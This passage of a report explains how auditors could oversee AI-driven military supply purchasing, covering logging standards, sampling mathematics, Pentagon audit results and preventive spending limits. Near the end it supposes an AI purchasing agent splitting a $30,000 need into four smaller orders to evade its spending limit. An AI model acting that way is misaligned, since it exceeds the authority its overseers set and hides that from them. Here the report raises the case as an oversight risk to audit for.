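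ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on event logs. An organisation that adopts it decides when to keep logs, but must at least keep them while the system is in use. The organisation can also omit a control if it justifies the omission. A certificate is therefore evidence that a supplier has a process for managing AI, but the supplier may not keep the logs an agency would need to reconstruct an order. To find out, the agency would have to read the supplier's statement of which controls apply and then look at an actual log.

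ISO/IEC 24970 deals more directly with the audit trail. It sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and an information model that gives log entries a shared structure. That structure would help an auditor combine one vendor's forecasting log with another's ordering log. The document became a draft international standard in 2025, and a draft can change before publication, so a contract that cites the standard needs to name the exact edition.

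Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A defence ministry could write an AI logging standard into its contracts without new legislation, as NATO members already do with the quality standard AQAP-2110.

### Which requirements could an inspector test?

An inspector can test a requirement if two competent people would usually agree, from the same evidence, on whether the organisation had met it. Many of the AI rules don't meet this standard because they depend on the word "appropriate".

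| Requirement | Can an inspector test it? | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable design documents and data sources (US principles) | Partly, by checking that the documents exist and match the system | Why the software bought these seals |
| Responsible AI in project requirements (US tenets) | Yes, by reading the requirements | Whether the contractor built what they describe |
| Real-time monitoring (US tenets) | Yes, by feeding in a faulty order and seeing whether anyone notices | Whether staff would notice a different fault |
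| Named senior officer and ethical risk assessment (JSP 936) | Yes | Whether the officer had time to do the job |
| "Appropriately understandable" AI (NATO) | Not without a national definition | Almost everything |
| Automatic event logs (EU, as a yardstick) | Yes | Whether the logs include the inputs that mattered |
| Event logs while the system is in use (ISO/IEC 42001) | Yes, if the organisation adopted the control | Whether it chose useful events to log |

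An agency can make a vague requirement testable by naming the people, the task and the time allowed. For example, it could replace "Staff must appropriately understand the inventory program," which people can interpret differently, with "A supply officer who did not build the program must be able to find the forecast, stock figure and rule behind any transfer within one hour." One hour may be the wrong limit, but an inspector could check whether an officer met it.

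The definition of AI also determines what an inspector can test. GAO cites the department's broad definition, which includes machines making predictions or taking actions that would normally require human intelligence. DLA's forecasting models clearly qualify, and its automated purchasing program arguably does too, although the agency's public statements about AI seem to omit that program.

### Would binding rules slow adoption?

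In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and called it unacceptable that the department worked on staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years. He argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI's behaviour does not fully match what people intended.

The argument has some force in logistics. A forecasting model can't reduce shortages until it is approved, and the delay can leave a helicopter grounded for lack of a seal. Detailed rules can also go out of date. A rule requiring agencies to record a language model's temperature, for instance, might mean little for a later design without that setting. Small suppliers could find the paperwork too expensive and leave the market to a few large ones.

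The department has long argued the opposite in its own policy. Its 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people are quicker to use a system they trust. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since good testing shows users where a system works and where it does not. Neither side has much evidence, and GAO's survey did not compare how quickly projects with and without strict requirements reached their users.

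The two sides may be talking about different kinds of rules. A committee that must approve every new version of a model will cause delay, especially if it does not meet for most of a year. A requirement to save the inputs to each order takes some design work and storage, but it need not delay an urgent order, because the software can write the record in milliseconds and nobody has to approve anything. For routine supply decisions, a government in a hurry could reasonably drop some of the approvals and make the records compulsory.

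Vendors' secrecy is a more difficult objection, because some companies would refuse to disclose fully how their models work, and a rule that required it might cost the armed forces access to the best models. But the agency can keep a decision record without the model's weights or training data. It already holds the stock figure, the forecast and the order, so the vendor only has to identify the version that ran and give notice before changing it.

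## How do auditors test millions of automated decisions?

If a supply agency stops requiring approval for routine orders but keeps records of them, someone still has to check those records. DLA had 3.6 million automated acquisition actions in fiscal 2025, far too many to review one by one, so auditors have to draw conclusions about most decisions without examining them.

### Testing controls or testing transactions

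In a controls-based audit, the auditor tests the procedures meant to keep transactions correct. For example, a payment system may block payment for seals unless the order, the depot's receipt and the supplier's invoice all match. If the auditor finds that this check worked all year, they need to test only a fairly small sample of payments.

In a substantive audit, the auditor examines transactions and balances directly, for example by comparing hundreds of payments with their invoices and counting the seals on the shelf. The auditor can also look for totals that make no sense, such as spending on seals that doubled in a year when flying hours rose by 5%.

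Auditors can choose how far to rely on an organisation's internal controls. US standards require them to understand the controls but not to test and rely on them, according to *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), by the inspector general of the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War (DoW). The less auditors rely on controls, the more they have to check transactions and balances directly. This substantive testing costs more because auditors visit more sites and staff have to find more documents.

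### Why three orders may be enough to test a fixed program

To test a purchasing program that must block any order above $10,000, an auditor can submit orders for $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001 and check that the program blocks only the third. A clerk who passes this test might still make a mistake later, but the program will apply the same limit to every order as long as its code and settings stay the same. The three test orders can therefore support a conclusion about a million real ones.

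The auditor then has to establish that the program did not change, by finding out who can alter it, checking the approval for each change, and comparing the version in use with the approved one. If three versions ran during the year, each needs its own test. The tables the program reads need the same checks, because a clerk who can edit the limit there can change the program's decisions without changing its code. The three orders also test only one rule, so finding a fault in currency conversion would require other test cases.

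This reasoning is much weaker for a learned model, which may have no single threshold to test. A model retrained every month is effectively 12 different programs a year. An AI agent can change whenever someone edits its instructions, tools or underlying model, and it may vary between runs even without any edits.

An auditor can test an agent's spending limit separately from the choices the agent makes within it. The gateway that enforces the limit is a fixed program, so a few test orders and good change records may be enough. The auditor has to sample the agent's choices, much as they would sample the work of a large office of clerks.

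### The federal manuals

GAO publishes most of the federal guidance on this work and has recently revised much of it. Its *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (FISCAM, 2026) replaced the 2024 edition in June. It gives auditors a method for assessing the design, implementation and operating effectiveness of controls in computer systems. For the $10,000 limit, an auditor would check whether such a limit could prevent the problem, whether someone had switched it on, and whether it worked throughout the year.

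GAO divided these controls into three groups when it described the previous edition. General controls cover whole systems and include rules on who can log in or change software. Application controls, such as the spending limit, are built into a particular program. User controls depend on people, such as an employee who investigates the orders the program blocks. Each type can fail separately, and a spending limit offers little protection if the general controls let anyone edit it.

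Auditors use FISCAM mainly in financial audits, alongside the *Financial Audit Manual*, which GAO maintains with the federal inspectors general. *Volume 1* (June 2026) contains the method, and *Volume 2* (June 2026) contains the detailed guidance.

Managers have their own standard, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book. It emphasises controls that prevent errors over those that find them later. It also has managers document how they assess significant changes, as GAO (2025) explained when it issued the revision. Replacing a fixed purchasing program with an agent would surely be such a change, so an auditor could ask for the assessment before testing any orders.

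Which editions of the Green Book and Yellow Book apply depends on the year under audit. The 2025 Green Book took effect for fiscal 2026, according to GAO. The 2024 revision of the Yellow Book, the government's auditing standards, covers financial audits of periods that begin on or after December 15, 2025. The federal fiscal year starts in October, so the first full fiscal year it covers is 2027.

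### How many cases to check

If 1% of decisions are wrong, each randomly chosen case has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that *n* cases are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditor needs enough cases to bring that figure down to 5%. For an error rate *p*, the number is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions among 3.6 million | Cases needed |
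|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 36,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3,600 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 360 | 29,956 |

The number of cases an auditor needs to check depends heavily on the error rate but hardly at all on the total number of orders. At an error rate of 1%, the auditor needs 294 cases from one day's 10,000 orders and 299 from a year's 3.6 million. At 0.1%, the auditor needs about ten times as many. Checking those 2,995 orders at half an hour each would take one person about 187 working days.

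An auditor who checks 299 random cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% could still mean almost 36,000 wrong decisions a year. To allow for one error in the sample and reach the same conclusion, the auditor has to check 473 cases.

A sample of 299 cases is large enough only if reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 80% of the wrong orders they look at, they need 373. A poor method can do more damage than a small sample, as DLA's flawed price reviews showed.

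Sampling also requires a complete list of orders, because an order missing from the list can't be selected, however large the sample. The Department of Defense can't yet guarantee such a list. In its *FY 2024 Agency Financial Report* (2024), managers acknowledged that they could not give reasonable assurance that the transactions behind the accounts were complete. An agency would have to check its AI purchasing agents' logs for missing orders against suppliers' invoices and depot receipts before sampling their decisions.

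An auditor who must reach a conclusion about each version of a model needs a separate sample for each. Testing 12 monthly versions for a 1% error rate would take 3,588 cases, or 299 per version. A single sample of 299 from the whole year could easily miss a bad version that ran only in August, since only about 25 of the cases would come from that month.

### Sampling for costly errors

In a simple random sample, a $500 order and a $50,000 order have the same chance of being selected. Suppose a program places 99,000 orders worth $500 each and 1,000 worth $50,000 each, and ten of the large orders are wrong. A random sample of 299 orders would include about three large ones and would have a 3% chance of catching a wrong one.

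An auditor can instead give each dollar an equal chance of selection, so a $50,000 order is 100 times as likely to come up as a $500 order. About half of the 299 selections would then be large orders, and the chance of catching at least one of the ten wrong ones rises to 78%. The auditor could also check all 1,000 large orders.

Weighting by value works badly for cheap but critical parts such as the helicopter seal, which need their own sample. If 2,000 of the 100,000 orders are for such parts and 20 of those are wrong, a general sample of 299 would include about six critical orders and have a 6% chance of finding any of the 20 errors. Drawing all 299 from the 2,000 critical orders raises the chance to about 96%.

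The software that buys parts shouldn't also decide which ones are critical. If it misclassified a flight-safety part as ordinary hardware, it would also remove that part from the sample most likely to expose the mistake.

Value is also a poor guide to decisions not to buy. An order that a program should have placed but didn't has a value of zero in the purchasing records. To find such orders, the auditor has to sample stock checks or work backwards from shortages.

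If a rule is exact and the records are complete, a computer can check every order instead of a sample. For example, it can compare each order with the spending limit or the list of barred suppliers. People can then spend their time on questions such as whether a unit needed the parts that were ordered.

### Nine audits without a clean opinion

Congress required the Department of Defense to have its full accounts audited from fiscal 2018. According to DoD OIG's *Understanding the Results of the Audit* (2024), the department began submitting accounts for audit in 1991 but long faced only limited checks. The first eight full audits, through fiscal 2025, all ended in a disclaimer, meaning the auditors could not get enough reliable evidence to form an opinion. News reports usually call this failing the audit, but a disclaimer isn't a finding that money is missing or that anyone committed fraud.

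More than 1,600 auditors worked on the fiscal 2025 audit, which covered $4.7 trillion in assets. They found 26 material weaknesses, which are internal control failures serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go undetected. They also issued 2,485 notices of specific problems, of which 1,911 repeated earlier ones. Auditors had reissued 622 of these notices every year since 2018.

Several of the weaknesses concern the controls that an auditor of automated decisions would most want to rely on. These include segregation of duties, access controls (who can use a system and what they can do in it) and configuration management (changes to software). DoW OIG names DLA's working capital fund, the account through which the agency buys and sells supplies, as a significant contributor to the weaknesses in all three. In much of the department, an auditor therefore can't be sure who could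 have changed a program, so the shortcut of testing a fixed program with three orders is hard to justify.

The department also has a separate material weakness in its records of inventory and stockpile materials, worth an estimated $155.4 billion, and DLA is again a significant contributor. In fiscal 2025, the department still couldn't put a value on its F-35 spare parts and equipment.

Software has contributed to the shortage of evidence. The fiscal 2024 report describes manual and system-generated accounting adjustments that had no supporting documents, and others that lacked approval at the right level. Unsupported adjustments were still a material weakness in the last two quarters of fiscal 2025, when the department's adjustments totalled more than $859 billion.

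The Pentagon received its ninth audit disclaimer on November 16, 2026. In *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, said that a majority of its assets had clean opinions for the first time. By his count, 14 of 25 separate sets of accounts, holding 56% of the assets, had clean opinions.

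That count seems to include opinions that auditors had not yet issued. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year* reports that only 12 clean opinions had arrived by then, one more than the year before, and that the department expected four more by February 2027. Two of the four belong to intelligence agencies whose reports are classified, and excluding them would give Hurst's 14. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), which carries the department's announcement, confirms that the 56% also includes pending opinions.

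### Checking the data before fixing the controls

The department must have a clean audit opinion by December 31, 2028, and has changed its strategy to meet that deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, reports that the department will combine 25 separate opinions into eight and that an independent accounting firm is taking over the department-wide audit. The department will also stop treating the number of material weaknesses as a main measure of progress. Hurst still wants to fix the weaknesses in the long term, but he said the immediate focus was "validating the data that supports our financial statements".

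This means a substantive audit. For inventory, auditors were to visit every significant military installation, count the stock and check its condition. The US Marine Corps is a precedent on a smaller scale, having received a clean opinion for fiscal 2023 and kept it despite several material weaknesses.

Hurst argues that the department can't modernise all of its financial systems in two years and that trying might delay the audit. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the accounts are right. DoW OIG accepts that the approach could produce a clean opinion, but warns that it won't necessarily resolve the weaknesses and that the department needs better controls to make its audits sustainable.

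An accurate balance can still hide an unauthorised automated purchase. When an agent splits a $30,000 need for seals into four smaller orders, as in the earlier example, an auditor who counts the 1,200 seals and checks the four invoices will find the accounts correct, even though the agent spent three times what its officer would have allowed in one order.

An earlier DoD OIG explanation sets a higher standard for accountability. The department should be able to show that its purchases met a valid need, and that it reported the goods correctly and stored or disposed of them properly. Counting stock can help auditors check the reporting and storage, but it can't show that anyone needed 1,200 seals.

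Auditors could check whether the software had authority to make a purchase without much extra work. When they select a purchase to check its amount, they can also ask for the decision record and the limits that applied when the decision was made. If they don't, a clean opinion in 2028 will be little evidence that the department's purchasing software stayed within its authority.

Merging the accounts could make DLA's errors harder to see as well. Hurst wants a single set of working capital fund accounts for fiscal 2027 that combines DLA with the US Transportation Command, the armed services and several smaller agencies. Auditors generally ignore errors too small to mislead a reader of the accounts. The threshold tends to rise with the totals, so auditors might ignore an error in the combined accounts that they would have counted in DLA's own.

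It is also unclear who would look for misuse. GAO reported on November 30 that the task force leading the audit effort, set up by the department in March 2026, has not been assigned responsibility for managing fraud risk. GAO also found no document giving the department's comptroller the power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow financial policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*. The department partly agreed with GAO's recommendations on oversight and authority.

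### When the auditor uses AI too

Substantive testing is labour-intensive, and the department hopes AI will reduce the work. CDO Magazine's *DOD Turns to AI to Fix Longstanding Audit Challenges* (2026) reports that Tom Harker, the department's deputy chief financial officer, called such testing too slow to meet the deadline. He wants AI to analyse transactions and find discrepancies in days instead of months, while bots collect the documents auditors request.

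Most of this work runs on the War Data Platform, the new name for Advana. Shawn Lennon told Vincent that the platform draws data from about 70 important systems and uses Palantir software to match transactions across them. The department also uses tools from xAI. The Straits Times reported that officials took statistical samples from 61 core systems on the platform for the fiscal 2026 audit.

This may allow auditors to test far more data, but it can't recover receipts that were never kept. It also creates a new risk, because any transactions the platform drops during import will be missing from both the accounts and the auditor's sample. Auditors can guard against this by taking some cases from the original systems, or by choosing seals on a shelf and tracing them back to the records.

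Independent examiners have tested the War Data Platform's controls, and the Department of War (2026) announced that the platform had received a clean opinion for November 17, 2025 to June 30, 2026. MyChesCo's *War Data Platform Clears Audit-Control Review* points out that such an opinion can reduce the separate testing that other systems need. But good controls over a platform don't show how often an AI tool running on it misses a bad transaction.

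The accuracy of automated decisions can be hard to measure. Suppose an AI tool screens 3.6 million actions, of which 0.1% are wrong. It catches 90% of the wrong actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3,240 | 360 |
| Right | 35,964 | 3,560,436 |

Staff would have to review 39,204 flagged actions, and only about one in 12 would be wrong. Those reviews would not find any of the 360 errors that the tool missed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, an auditor would need to check about 29,600 unflagged actions.

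Planting known errors in a copy of the data is much cheaper. If an auditor plants 59 errors and the tool catches them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of similar errors. Real errors may be different, though, especially if someone is trying to avoid detection. The planted cases should therefore include methods from known frauds, and the tool's developers shouldn't know which cases were planted.

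The auditor also needs records of the AI tool used in the audit, including its version, its instructions and the cases it dismissed. A second AI could check that tool, but then someone would have to check the second AI. The auditor can end this chain only with evidence that doesn't depend on a model, such as a physical count or a confirmation from the supplier.

### Does an audit come too late?

An annual audit comes too late to stop a bad order. The fiscal 2025 accounts covered the year to September 30, 2025, and the inspector general issued the audit opinion on December 18. By then, a fault that began on the first day of the fiscal year could have run for 443 days, although auditors might have noticed it during the audit.

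The cost depends on what other checks the agency has. Suppose a wrong setting affects 1% of 10,000 daily orders and wastes $3,000 on each.

| Check | What the fault could cost |
|---|---|
| Annual audit alone, with the error found after 443 days | $132.9 million |
| Random review of 100 orders a day | $900,000 in the three days needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
| Automatic limit of $100,000 a day on wasted spending of this kind | $100,000 a day until someone fixes the setting |
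| Hold on every affected order | Nothing, if the reviewer rejects them all |

The last two rows apply only if software can recognise the suspicious orders, perhaps by quantities several times higher than usual. A limit caps the damage, while a hold delays an order until a person releases it. Both follow the Green Book's preference for prevention.

Holds are practical only if they are selective. Reviewing 100 held orders a day at 15 minutes each would take about three people, while reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 300. Holding an urgent order can also do more harm than the error it prevents. Software could release an order for blood immediately and alert a supervisor, but hold an unusually large order for office chairs until morning.

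An agent that pays 15% too much for ordinary quantities of seals might never reach a limit or trigger a hold, so the agency would still need later reviews to find the overpayments. Auditors also have to test the limits themselves, because a limit can be too loose, as PACE's price formula was for large purchases.
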